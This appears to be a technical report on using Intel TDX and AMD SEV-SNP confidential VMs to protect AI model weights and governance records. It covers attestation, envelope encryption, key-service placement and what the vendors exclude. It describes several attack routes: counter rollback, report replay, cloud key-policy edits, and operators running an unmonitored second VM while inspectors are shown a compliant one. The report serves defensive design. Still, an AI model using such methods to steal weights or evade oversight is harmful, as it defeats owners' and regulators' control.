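# Confidential enclaves for AI model weights and governance state on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

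## Why AI weights and governance records need protection while in use

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. Intel's technology for this on server processors is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP, which stands for Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging. Both run a whole virtual machine in memory that the processor encrypts and protects, so that the server's operator should not be able to read or change the machine's data. An AI system needs this protection for its model weights, which can be copied by anyone who can read them, and for its governance records, such as policies, licences and usage counts, which determine what the system may do.

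### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

Disk encryption protects a file in storage, and network encryption protects it in transit. Neither protects it once a program opens it, because a processor needs the actual numbers to compute with them. Inference, the running of a trained model on an input, consists largely of matrix multiplications over the input and the weights, so it needs full access to both, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which rules them out for interactive use of models with billions of parameters.

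So the weights end up in memory in readable form, and on a rented server the customer does not control that memory. Cloud providers share each physical machine among customers using a hypervisor, the host software that creates virtual machines and divides processor time and memory among them. A virtual machine looks to its user like a separate computer, but *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that the hypervisor manages its memory and can therefore read it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that providers can access the memory of the virtual machines they host "without any restrictions".

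Suppose a company trains a language model and rents a server to run it. The company encrypts the weight file before uploading it and accepts only encrypted connections. When the service starts, the virtual machine decrypts the file into memory. An administrator at the provider, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can then copy the weights from memory to disk. The company's encryption protected the weights in storage and in transit, but not while they were in use.

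Governance records have a similar gap, though the danger is more alteration than theft. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a control system that writes every authorisation decision to an append-only ledger. The system links each entry to the earlier ones with a hash and signs it with a key that never leaves a key-management service. The paper acknowledges that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history and sign it again. Anyone holding an earlier export could detect the rewrite, but the design would not prevent it.

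### What a trusted execution environment adds

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines confidential computing as "the protection of data in use" by computation in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated region of computation that offers some level of assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter its data or alter its code. Outsiders include the host operating system, the hypervisor, the administrators and the owner of the building. When the enclave is an entire virtual machine, as with TDX and SEV-SNP, it is called a confidential VM.

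Memory encryption does much of the work. The processor reads a piece of memory, decrypts it with a key specific to that virtual machine, computes, and encrypts the result again on its way out. Software cannot reach the key, whatever its privileges. The hypervisor still hands out memory and processor time, but where it used to see weights it sees ciphertext. (It can still watch *which* addresses the machine touches.)

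On its own this does not help the company much. The provider's hypervisor starts the virtual machine, and the company is somewhere else. It has no way of knowing whether the machine really is confidential, or whether it contains the company's software or a doctored copy. Remote attestation is the answer to that, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The company uploads its encrypted weights, together with a program that can load them. The program contains no secrets, since the provider can read it.
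2. The hypervisor starts the confidential VM, and the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the initial contents. This hash is the measurement. Changing one byte of the program changes it.
3. The VM generates a fresh key pair and obtains a report from the hardware that contains the measurement, the firmware version and the new public key. A key that the processor vendor has certified signs the report.
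4. The company's key server checks the signature back to the vendor, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and rejects firmware with known holes. If everything matches, it encrypts the weight key so that only this VM can open it.
5. The VM decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The fourth step is key release. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of remote attestation and lists the protection of a machine-learning model as a use case. It calls the VM the attester, the party that checks the report the verifier, and the party that acts on the result the relying party. The company in the example is both the verifier and the relying party.

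ANSSI notes that a valid signature without the right measurement shows only that a genuine enclave exists somewhere, and an attacker could have captured the report there and replayed it. Some sources also use "attestation" for more than the hardware-signed report. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* extends the term to paperwork that documents a model's approved uses, and Oswal and Cadeddu use it for their signed ledger.

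The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the hypervisor and the host operating system. Confidential computing removes both, leaving the processor, its firmware and the software inside the VM. In practice, some of the cloud provider's code often stays in the TCB. ANSSI found that providers commonly supply the firmware that boots a confidential VM and do not let customers inspect it fully.

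The root of trust is the part of the TCB that all the checking depends on. One definition in *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Birkholz and colleagues say the term usually covers components for which no evidence exists, so someone, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for them. The manufacturer is Intel for TDX and AMD for SEV-SNP. Gloria Z notes that whoever holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip.

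### What there is to protect

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines weights as all the learnable parameters that a developer derives by training a model on massive datasets. Weights are a compact target, a single digital artifact, so it at least makes sense to keep them in an enclave. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads and which nobody can isolate as a single artifact. Memory is only one of the routes an attacker can take to the weights. Irregular, the company that Lahav runs, gives the RAND report's count of distinct attack routes as 38 in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

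Weights do nothing until a program runs them and acts on the output. This program is the decision logic, usually called the harness in AI agents. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) identifies four core elements: a loop that alternates reasoning and action, tools such as file access, management of the model's context, and guardrails that intervene at runtime. According to *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026), the behaviour of agents such as Claude Code depends on the harness as well as the model. An enclave that protected the weights but left the harness open to tampering would keep the model secret and give little assurance about what the system does.

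The third asset is the data that determines what an AI system may do: policies and their versions, approvals, licences, usage counters, revocations and audit records. It has no settled name, so this report calls it governance state. Private signing keys belong with it because their signatures make approvals and records valid.

AI weights and governance records need different kinds of protection. Secrecy means outsiders cannot read the data, and integrity means they cannot change it. Freshness means the data is the latest version, and availability means it is there when the system needs it.

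| Item | What matters most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted weights | Secrecy | Nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Key that decrypts the weights | Secrecy, controlled use | Release to the wrong program gives the weights away |
| Agent loop and tool interface | Integrity | Altered code can turn a harmless output into a harmful action |
| Guardrails and filters | Integrity | Without them the model runs outside its agreed limits |
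| System prompt and working context | Secrecy | The context contains users' data |
| Policy and its version number | Integrity, freshness | An old policy may allow what the current one forbids |
| Approvals and licences | Integrity, freshness | A forged or withdrawn approval can look like a live one |
| Usage counter | Freshness, integrity | An old value gives back an allowance already spent |
| Revocations and stop switch | Freshness, availability | A stop order has to arrive, and in time |
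| Audit log | Integrity | A missing entry misleads as much as a false one |
| Private signing key | Secrecy, controlled use | Whoever can use it can issue approvals |

Secrecy matters most for the items at the top of the table and less for those further down. A regulator may well want the policy published, but a rollback to an older state would do harm. Suppose the company's licence allows a customer one million requests, and the counter stands at 900,000. The operator shuts the VM down, restores last week's disk, on which the counter stood at 200,000, and restarts the VM. The customer regains 700,000 requests, even though the old data carries valid signatures, the encryption is intact and the measurement is correct. Memory encryption does not prevent this, and the Confidential Computing Consortium lists rollback and replay among the "grey areas" that some vendors count as in scope and others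 do not.

Keeping a signing key secret is not enough, because an attacker who can get the enclave to sign whatever he submits has little need to read the key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes signing services designed to limit this risk. They keep the key in a TEE, never give it to the agent, and check each request against value caps, rate limits and lists of permitted destinations before signing. Similar reasoning underlies proposals to put governance state and keys in their own enclave, separate from the weights.

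Availability is the one need the hardware clearly does not meet. The platform operator can still switch the machine off, cut its network or refuse to start the VM, as NVIDIA acknowledges for its own reference design in *Trust & Threat Model*. For weights, this means an outage. A stop switch is harder to handle because the designer has to decide what the model does when it cannot reach the switch. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks the switch on every authorisation and refuses the action if the switch is unreachable. They accept that failures of the control system then become failures of the service.

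### Who distrusts whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic name three parties to inference and assume that each treats the others as potential attackers. The model owner fears that the service provider or a customer will copy the weights. The data owner, such as a hospital that sends patient records to the model, fears that the provider or the model owner will read or keep the records. The service provider wants to host the weights and the data without having access to either, and worries that the model owner's code might leak data belonging to the provider's clients. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties be able to audit the enclave's source code. They also warn that if one party alone controls the build, the others cannot tell whether the running program matches the source they read.

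Governance adds an outside overseer, such as a regulator, an auditor or a treaty inspector. Gloria Z suggests that the overseer could request attestations as a customer does and confirm that a service applies its safety filters and keeps its logs, without seeing any user's data. But the model owner, the likely victim in the rented-server example, is a suspect here and has physical possession of the hardware. The overseer worries that the owner will work with the operator, which may be the same company. They could show the inspector a compliant confidential VM while running a second one on the same machine, with a different model and no monitoring, and the first VM's attestation would reveal nothing about the second.

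Confidential computing is aimed mainly at malicious administrators, one of four kinds of attacker that ANSSI distinguishes. The others are another tenant on the same machine, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes the goal as reducing the operator's access until it is no longer "an economically or logically viable attack", though it notes that states and some academics may judge viability differently. It excludes invasive physical attacks and tampering at chip manufacture from its scope but includes simpler physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the memory bus. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their own security targets. Confidential computing also does not protect against faults inside the enclave. If the inference code has a vulnerability or writes users' prompts to a log,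 data can leak even when the hardware works as intended.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing for weights that must withstand theft attempts by states, on conditions that include protection against physical attack. ANSSI judges the technology a useful extra layer but "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. The two positions are compatible if today's products fail RAND's conditions. Deciding whether TDX and SEV-SNP do so requires establishing which of the needs in the table they meet, against which of these parties, and what evidence there is from proofs, attacks and working systems.

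## What the Intel and AMD specifications promise and exclude

Intel's and AMD's documents define which attacks count as failures of their technology. Both companies promise to stop an administrator from reading model weights by dumping a confidential VM's memory through the hypervisor, but neither promises to stop one who gets the weights with a probe on the memory bus.

A hypervisor has to allocate memory, start and pause virtual machines, and pass data to devices. On an ordinary server, each of these jobs lets it read or change what it handles. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both aim to limit this access. Intel moves the sensitive part of the work into its own software, which the hypervisor has to call. AMD leaves more of the work with the hypervisor and has the processor check the results.

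### How TDX isolates a virtual machine

In its white paper on TDX, Intel promises confidentiality and integrity for memory and processor registers, correct address translation, secure delivery of interrupts, and remote attestation. Much of the technology in TDX predates it. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), at IBM Research, list its building blocks as Intel's virtualization extensions, multi-key memory encryption, and Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an earlier enclave technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole VM.

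The main new component is the TDX module, software that Intel writes and signs. It runs in a separate processor mode, Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM), and occupies a reserved range of memory that the hypervisor cannot access. The host has to load the module again after every reboot. According to an early white paper from Intel, an Intel-authenticated loader records the module's measurement and security version number in hardware registers, then copies the module into the reserved range. A remote verifier can later use those values to identify the running module. Once the module is loaded, the hypervisor must call it to create, allocate memory to or run a trust domain (Intel's name for a confidential VM).

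Each trust domain has its own memory key. The memory controller holds many keys, and every memory access carries a number that selects one. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, TDX reserves some of these numbers as private, and only code in SEAM mode can use them. The hypervisor can still address the physical memory, but it cannot request decryption with a trust domain's key.

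Normally, the hypervisor writes a second set of page tables that maps each VM's own memory addresses to physical memory, so it could swap one encrypted page for another without decrypting either. In TDX, the module keeps the tables for a domain's private pages, which Intel calls the secure extended page table, and the hypervisor can only request changes. The module also records the owner of every physical page so that no page serves two domains at once. A page added after launch arrives blank, and the domain has to accept it before use. One bit in each address marks the pages that the domain shares with the host, typically for network and disk traffic, and the hypervisor maps those itself.

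Host software might also try to write to the physical memory directly. TDX has two levels of defence against this, and the server's firmware settings determine which one applies:

- **Logical integrity** attaches one ownership bit to each 64-byte line of memory. A write from outside the domain clears the bit, and the processor raises an error when the domain next reads that line. A read from outside returns zeros and not even ciphertext.
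- **Cryptographic integrity** adds a 28-bit code that the processor computes from the line with a secret key. This also catches changes that someone makes to the memory chips behind the processor's back. A random change has about a one in 268 million chance of passing, and a failed check stops the domain.

Neither level detects an exact replay. An attacker on the memory bus can record a line with its bit and its code and restore all three later, and they will still match. Intel's 2021 white paper states that TDX "does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks".

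For measurement, TDX provides one launch register and four runtime registers. As the module builds the domain, it hashes the domain's initial pages into the launch register, then freezes that register. Software inside the domain can extend the runtime registers but not reset them. Each extension replaces the old value with SHA-384(old value ‖ new hash), where ‖ means joining the two, so the final value depends on everything recorded and on the order. Model weights are far too big to be part of the boot image, but a program that the launch register covers can hash the weight file and extend a runtime register with the result before starting the model. A verifier who trusts that program learns which weights it loaded.

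### How a TDX report gets its signature, and what replaces SGX

The measurements do not leave the machine with a signature that an outsider can check. Intel's enabling guide for TDX describes a relay between the domain and a second enclave:

1. The domain supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data and asks for a local report. The hardware produces one with the measurements, the security-critical attributes and the supplied data.
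2. The processor authenticates the report with a secret that never leaves it, so only something on the same machine can check it.
3. The domain sends the report to a quote generation service on the host. The service contains the quoting enclave, which is an SGX enclave.
4. The quoting enclave confirms that the report comes from the same host and signs it with a private key that Intel's certificates vouch for. The signed report is called a quote.

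The host's software can drop a quote but cannot alter one without invalidating the signature. A platform certificate backs the signing key. The server's owner gets this certificate by registering the machine with Intel at first boot, and must register again after adding or replacing a processor. In direct registration, Intel stores the machine's platform keys, which arrive encrypted to Intel's registration server. The trusted computing base therefore includes Intel's handling of these keys as well as its chips.

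*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) describes a global signing key that Intel manages and an attestation process that needs to contact Intel online. Intel's own guide, the better authority, instead describes a certificate for each platform and requires production systems to cache certificates rather than call Intel each time. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) criticises the quoting keys as long-lived and warns that a leak would affect millions of devices. With a certificate per platform, an attacker who obtains one key cannot impersonate other machines. The attacker can still sign a quote for any measurement, though, and a verifier that accepts every genuine Intel platform will accept that quote.

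Intel announced on October 9, 2026 that its Diamond Rapids processors will be the last Xeons with SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Existing platforms will have support into the early 2030s. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), says the main problem with SGX is that it is hard to adopt, because developers have to adapt their programs to it, while TDX runs existing software in a whole VM. Current TDX quotes are unaffected, but a Xeon without SGX cannot run the present quoting enclave and needs another way to sign quotes.

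The likely replacement for SGX in quoting moves the signing into TDX itself. Intel's list of TDX documents includes a specification for a "TDX Module Extension for Quoting", dated February 2026 and still open for community review. A quoting component must check local reports and obtain a key that nothing else on the machine can get, and SGX currently supplies both functions. Intel (2026) rewrote its specification of the processor's side of TDX in August. The new version includes the instructions SEAMVERIFYREPORT and SEAMGETKEY, whose names suggest they would supply the same functions in SEAM mode. This is an inference, because Intel does not call the extension SGX's successor. If it is right, security will depend more on the TDX module and its extensions, and verifiers will need new software because they currently check the SGX quoting enclave's identity as part of every quote.

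### How SEV-SNP isolates a virtual machine

AMD has no counterpart to the TDX module. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), traces the design through several generations. The first SEV gave each VM its own memory encryption key but left its registers readable whenever the VM paused. SEV-ES encrypted the registers. SEV-SNP added protection against a hypervisor that rearranges or replaces encrypted memory.

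The Platform Security Processor (PSP), which AMD now calls the AMD Secure Processor, is a small ARM processor on the same chip as the main cores. It starts before them and runs its own firmware. It generates a random key for each VM and loads it into the memory controller through a connection that the hypervisor cannot reach. The controller encrypts data only on its way out to memory, so data in the main processor's caches is unencrypted. Keys are 128 bits long on the processors code-named Milan and 256 bits on Genoa and later. The controller can hold a limited number of keys, typically a few hundred, and a host with more confidential VMs than that must switch them in and out.

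The hypervisor still writes the second set of page tables. Without decrypting anything, it can try to point an address at a different page, restore an old copy of a page, map two addresses to one page, or write random bytes. The Reverse Map Table (RMP) is designed to stop these attacks. It has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, or about 4 gigabytes per terabyte. Each entry records which VM owns the page, the page's address within that VM, and whether the VM has accepted it. The processor checks the entry whenever the VM reads or writes a private page and whenever the hypervisor tries to write to one.

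Take a usage counter that a governance program keeps in memory, at the VM's address A, in physical page X. An attacker who controls the hypervisor wants the program to read something else at A, and prepares a page Y:

1. The hypervisor assigns page Y to the VM at address A. The instruction for this always marks the page as not yet accepted, and the hardware offers no way round that.
2. The hypervisor changes its page tables so that A leads to Y.
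3. The program reads the counter. The processor finds that Y has the right owner and the right address, but that the VM has not accepted it, and raises an exception inside the VM.
4. The VM knows that it accepted a page at A once already. It should conclude that the host has interfered, and stop.

The last step depends on the VM's own kernel. If the kernel accepted the page again, the hypervisor could switch A between the two pages at will, so AMD's integrity guarantee partly depends on the kernel refusing to do so. If the kernel follows this rule, a read of private memory returns what the VM last wrote there or causes an exception. The guarantee holds against host software but not against someone who alters the memory chips, because the processor does not attach a code to the memory contents as TDX's cryptographic integrity does.

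The RMP check does not cover hypervisor *reads* of a VM's pages, because the hypervisor sees only ciphertext. But AMD's encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who watches an address can tell when its value changes and when an earlier value returns. Researchers used this to infer secrets from running VMs. Recent AMD processors offer ciphertext hiding, which stops the memory controller from returning ciphertext to anyone but its owner. A VM can require the feature as a condition of launching. The leak remains on older processors and where the feature is off.

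A VM still needs the hypervisor to provide disks, a network and information about the processor. When the VM runs an instruction that needs the hypervisor's help, the hardware first raises an exception inside the VM, and the VM's handler copies only the necessary values into a page it shares with the host. The handler cannot assume the answer is correct, though it can compare some answers with known values. It cannot check what a disk or network card returns, so the VM must encrypt and authenticate that traffic itself. Newer extensions on both platforms, AMD's Trusted I/O and Intel's TDX Connect, let a VM give a device access to its protected memory once the device has attested. Large models need this more than most workloads because they run on accelerators.

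### How AMD measures and signs

The PSP measures a VM one page at a time while loading it. For each page, it hashes together the current digest, a SHA-384 hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. The result becomes the new digest, so loading the same pages in a different order or at different addresses gives a different measurement. In a typical direct boot, the measurement covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, its initial file system and command line, and the processor's starting state. It does not cover disks the VM mounts later, programs the VM downloads or anything that changes while the VM runs.

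The AMD report has no equivalent of TDX's runtime registers. Narayanan and colleagues used a virtual TPM instead, a software version of the chip in which ordinary computers record their boot measurements. They run it inside the confidential VM, at a higher privilege level than the operating system, and put a hash of its public key into the report data. The PSP's signature then authenticates the virtual TPM, which in turn attests to later software.

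The PSP also signs the report, without a second enclave. Its signing key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), derives from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture and from the firmware and microcode versions, so each chip has a different key that changes with each update. The derivation is one-way, so a key stolen from an old version does not yield the key for a new one. An attacker who installs outdated firmware with a known vulnerability and obtains its key can forge reports, but they will carry the outdated version, and a verifier that sets a minimum version will reject them. This protection fails if someone extracts the secret from which the keys for all versions derive, as researchers have done on Milan chips.

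The certificate chain has three levels. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, the intermediate key signs a certificate for each combination of chip and version, and the certified key signs the report. AMD offers an alternative key, the VLEK, to cloud providers that do not want customers to identify individual chips. Its certificate leaves out the chip's identity. AMD keeps the seeds for VLEKs.

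### One attestation, field by field

Suppose the company in the earlier example has rented an AMD machine. Its key server sends the VM a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The VM generates a key pair and uses SHA-512 to hash the nonce together with the new public key. It then asks the PSP for a report with the 64-byte hash in the report-data field. A key that only the VM and the PSP hold protects the request, so the hypervisor can block it but not change it.

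The key server first checks the report's signature. It reads the chip's identity and version from the report, fetches the matching certificate from AMD and follows the chain up to AMD's root. Asad and colleagues stress that the verifier should compare that root with a copy it already has, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. The server also checks whether AMD has revoked any of the certificates. The company then knows that a genuine AMD chip made the report, but it needs the report's fields to learn what is running on the chip.

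| Field | What the company checks | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | It equals the value computed from the company's own build | The VM started from exactly these bytes | Whether the program has flaws, or what it loaded later |
| Debug flag | It is off | The host cannot use the debug interface to decrypt memory | Whether the program leaks data by itself |
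| Reported TCB version | It is at or above a minimum | The signing key belongs to firmware without the holes known so far | Whether there are holes that nobody has reported |
| Platform information | Ciphertext hiding is on, and the memory check at boot has finished | The host has these protections | Settings that the report does not include |
| Report data: nonce | The hash contains the nonce just sent | The VM asked for the report after the company sent the nonce | Whether the files on the VM's disk are current |
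| Report data: public key | The hash contains the key that arrived with the report | The measured VM chose this key | Whether someone had broken into the VM before it chose |
| Chip identity | It is on a list, if the company keeps one | Which chip made the report | Where the chip is and who can touch it |

It is essential that the signed report include a hash of the VM's public key. Without it, the provider could run an unmodified copy of the VM, take its valid report, and send that to the company with the provider's own public key. Every other field would be correct, so the company would encrypt the weight key with the provider's public key. With the hash in the report, the company can see that the key it received doesn't match.

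The report also has a host-data field, which the hypervisor fills in. The same signature covers this field and the one the VM fills in, but for host data it shows only what the hypervisor supplied. A verifier that confuses the two fields treats the operator's data as the VM's.

The report lists four TCB versions: the one running now, the one used to derive the signing key, the one at launch, and the oldest one the machine will roll back to. The first two can differ for a while after an update because AMD needs time to publish new certificates. Newer reports also list which fixes were active at launch and which are active now, because installing new firmware does not always activate a given fix.

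To check the measurement, the company has to predict it, which requires a build that is reproducible to the byte. A different timestamp inside a single file makes the comparison fail. An outside overseer who wants to check the program, and not just recognise it, has to repeat the build from source. AMD offers an easier option, the identity block, in which the VM's owner signs the expected measurement beforehand. The PSP launches the VM only if its measurement matches, and puts a hash of the owner's signing key in the report. A verifier can then accept any VM that a known key has authorised. This suits a company that updates its own software every week, but it suits a regulator less well because whoever holds the signing key can change the program without asking the regulator.

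This report does not include the weights. The VM loads them from disk after launch, so the measured program has to check them, for instance against a hash in its own code. On TDX, the company could also read the hash from a runtime register. A TDX quote has close equivalents of the report's other fields, including a launch measurement, a debug attribute, version numbers for the TDX module and the platform, and the same 64 bytes of report data.

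### Where the two platforms differ

Weerasena and colleagues describe the main difference as one between a central monitor in firmware and enforcement spread through the hardware. The contrast is real, but it can mislead because AMD's PSP also runs firmware, and a bug there is as serious as a bug in the TDX module. Intel's approach changes how much routine memory management passes through software. Intel publishes the module's source code, so outsiders can at least look for bugs.

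| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces isolation | The TDX module, in a protected processor mode | The processor's RMP check; the PSP handles keys and launch |
| Who signs | An SGX quoting enclave on the same machine | The PSP |
| What the certificate identifies | The registered platform | The chip and its firmware version, or only the version (VLEK) |
| What the user trusts | Intel's processor, loader, TDX module, quoting enclave and key handling | AMD's processor, microcode, PSP firmware and key handling |
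| Integrity against host software | Page tables held by the module, plus an ownership bit | RMP check, plus acceptance of pages by the VM |
| Integrity against changes to the memory chips | Optional 28-bit code | No code |
| Software loaded after launch | Four runtime registers | Needs an addition such as a virtual TPM |
| Freshness of memory | Against host software, not physical replay | Against host software, not physical replay |
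| Freshness of the report | Verifier's nonce | Verifier's nonce |
| Freshness of files on disk | None | None |

The last row matters most for governance state. Both platforms stop the hypervisor from restoring an old usage counter in a running VM's memory, but neither prevents the disk rollback described earlier. After that rollback, the restarted VM will still produce a valid attestation report with a fresh nonce. Any design that keeps counters, revocations or policy versions in an enclave therefore has to use something other than these protections to ensure that they are current.

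Trusted components also have to be updated when someone finds a vulnerability in them. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes this process, called TCB recovery, in which Intel issues updated components, the parties deploy them, and verifiers use attestation to confirm the update. According to the enabling guide, the data that verifiers rely on is valid for 30 days. A verifier that refreshes this data only when it expires could therefore keep accepting a vulnerable platform for most of a month after Intel has declared the old version out of date.

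### What both vendors exclude

**Denial of service.** In the 2021 white paper, protecting a VM against a host that refuses to run it is "not a security objective" of TDX. Asad and colleagues also exclude this protection for AMD and advise customers to get availability from redundancy and service contracts. The hypervisor's control over scheduling also affects licences that expire, because a program does not detect time passing while the host has it paused. Recent AMD processors can give a VM a time counter that the hypervisor cannot skew, but the counter is optional and the attestation report does not directly show whether it is on. The VM also needs a trustworthy source for the calendar date, which the counter does not supply.

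Intel and AMD do not promise protection against many side channels. A VM shares caches and other parts of the processor with the host, and the host can see which pages the VM touches and how long its operations take. AMD has closed some of these leaks, most clearly with ciphertext hiding, and leaves the rest outside its threat model. Intel leaves much of the responsibility to the developers of the software inside the VM. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), an announcement about research that inferred data from confidential VMs, attributes the leak to memory accesses that depend on secrets and points developers to Intel's guidance on avoiding them. Avoiding them is hard for AI software because a language model begins by looking up each token of the prompt in a large table, so which memory it accesses depends on the secret prompt.

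In its 2021 white paper, Intel said that TDX offers limited protection against physical attacks that capture, modify or relocate memory contents, but not against replay. After researchers used a device on the memory bus to read secrets from DDR5 servers, Intel (2025) said that the work did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. A buyer should go by the 2025 statement. AMD also excludes such attacks, although its firmware now checks at boot for one cheap form of memory tampering and reports the result.

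The exclusion of physical attacks puts the customer in an odd position, as Asad and colleagues point out, because the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building too. Under the threat model, the customer treats that company as an attacker when it acts through software but trusts it with physical access to the machine. Intel has started to address this with Platform Ownership Endorsements, a December 2025 scheme that lets a remote party establish who physically controls a server. That should help a model owner who trusts one large cloud provider's buildings but not an unknown reseller's. It does little for an inspector checking on a developer that owns its own data centre, because the endorsement would only confirm that the developer controls the server.

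TDX and SEV-SNP do not protect against faults in the guest's own code. If an attacker takes over the inference server through a bug, the hardware keeps protecting the compromised program from the host. Attestation does not help, because the measurement identifies the program that started and does not describe its behaviour. An image that contained a back door from the start still produces a valid measurement, and a report made at launch will not reveal a break-in an hour later.

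Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP protects against a back door in the vendor's chips, a leak of its root keys or an exploitable hole in its signed firmware. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. That works well for a company worried about a cloud provider's staff. An overseer who has to satisfy a rival state may find it harder to accept, because both vendors are American companies and an attestation report cannot show that the company whose key signs it is trustworthy.

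## Designs that keep model weights inside an enclave

Attestation lets a remote party learn which program a confidential VM started. To protect model weights, a designer has to use attestation to control which programs receive the decryption key. The weights are always encrypted outside the VM, and the key goes only to a program that their owner has approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design of this kind in June 2025. NVIDIA's reference architecture and a research system called EnclaveX have much the same structure.

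### From the finished model to the first answer

The service runs on a host owned by the cloud provider. Ordinary programs on the host start the enclave and pass its traffic through one predefined channel to storage, the key service and users. The enclave contains a generic loader, a program that decrypts a model, loads it and runs it on users' inputs. The loader holds no secrets and works with many models, so its code, and therefore its measurement, seldom has to change.

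The design uses envelope encryption, which involves two keys. A data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the weights. A key encryption key (KEK) encrypts the DEK, a step known as wrapping. Suppose the company from the earlier example has one terabyte of weights, W, and a 32-byte DEK. It stores two items with the provider:

- the encrypted weights, C = Enc(DEK, W)
- the wrapped key, D = Enc(KEK, DEK)

A key service holds the KEK and handles only D. To replace the KEK, the company re-encrypts D, which is only a few bytes, without re-encrypting the terabyte of weights.

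| Step | What happens | Who holds the KEK | Who has the DEK in readable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | The company encrypts the weights with the DEK, and the key service wraps the DEK | Key service | The company and the key service, which then delete it |
| Storage | The provider stores C and D | Key service | Nobody |
| Launch | The provider starts the loader, which generates an ephemeral key pair | Key service | Nobody |
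| Request | The enclave sends D and an attestation report that vouches for its ephemeral public key | Key service | Nobody |
| Release | The key service checks the report, unwraps D and encrypts the DEK with the ephemeral public key | Key service | Key service, briefly |
| Decryption and inference | The enclave recovers the DEK, decrypts the weights and runs the model | Key service | The enclave |

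Only the enclave holds the ephemeral private key, which it generates for this session and loses when it stops. The provider handles C, D, the loader's code and the key service's encrypted reply, but none of these lets it read the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the encrypted copy still needs some care, because a thief can keep it for years and wait for the KEK to leak or for someone to break the cipher. Their design also begins with a finished model. If the company trained the model outside an enclave, it has an unencrypted copy, which is much easier to steal than attacking the enclave would be. They suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy after provisioning or training the model inside an enclave.

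Whether to keep users' prompts secret is a separate decision. A user can encrypt a prompt with a key that attestation shows belongs to the enclave, so that only the enclave can read it. Alternatively, the provider can decrypt prompts on arrival and pass them to the enclave, which keeps the weights secret but not the prompts.

### Where the key service runs

Whoever controls the key service decides which programs get the weights, so where that service runs matters as much as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

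The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, since some of these services can already check enclave attestations. But the policy that controls when the service releases a key is a setting in a cloud account, so an account administrator can change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, edits that key's policy to gain access, and asks the service to decrypt the weights, all without touching the enclave. The provider could do the same without stealing an account, so relying on its key service defeats the purpose of the enclave if the company distrusts the provider.

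The company can instead run the key service on its own machine, so that a stolen cloud account is no longer enough. It then has to protect the KEK, secure a connection over an outside network, and write code that validates attestation reports. A mistake in that code could let a malicious enclave pass the check. An intruder on the company's machine or a bribed employee could still edit the policy, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that this placement eliminates the risk of an attacker doing so seems too strong.

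If the key service runs inside the inference enclave, the KEK never leaves that enclave, and no outside administrator can redirect it. However, some VM-based enclaves have no persistent storage and cannot regenerate the same secret after a restart, so the company has to keep an enclave running permanently and store the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut could then destroy the KEK and make the encrypted weights inaccessible. A bug in the inference code could also expose the KEK as well as the weights.

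A separate enclave for the key service avoids that last problem. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this design, which ran on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H200 GPU. The user attests the key service before giving it a policy that lists the acceptable measurements, so the user knows which code will enforce the policy. Designs that protect keys for signing approvals separate their enclaves similarly.

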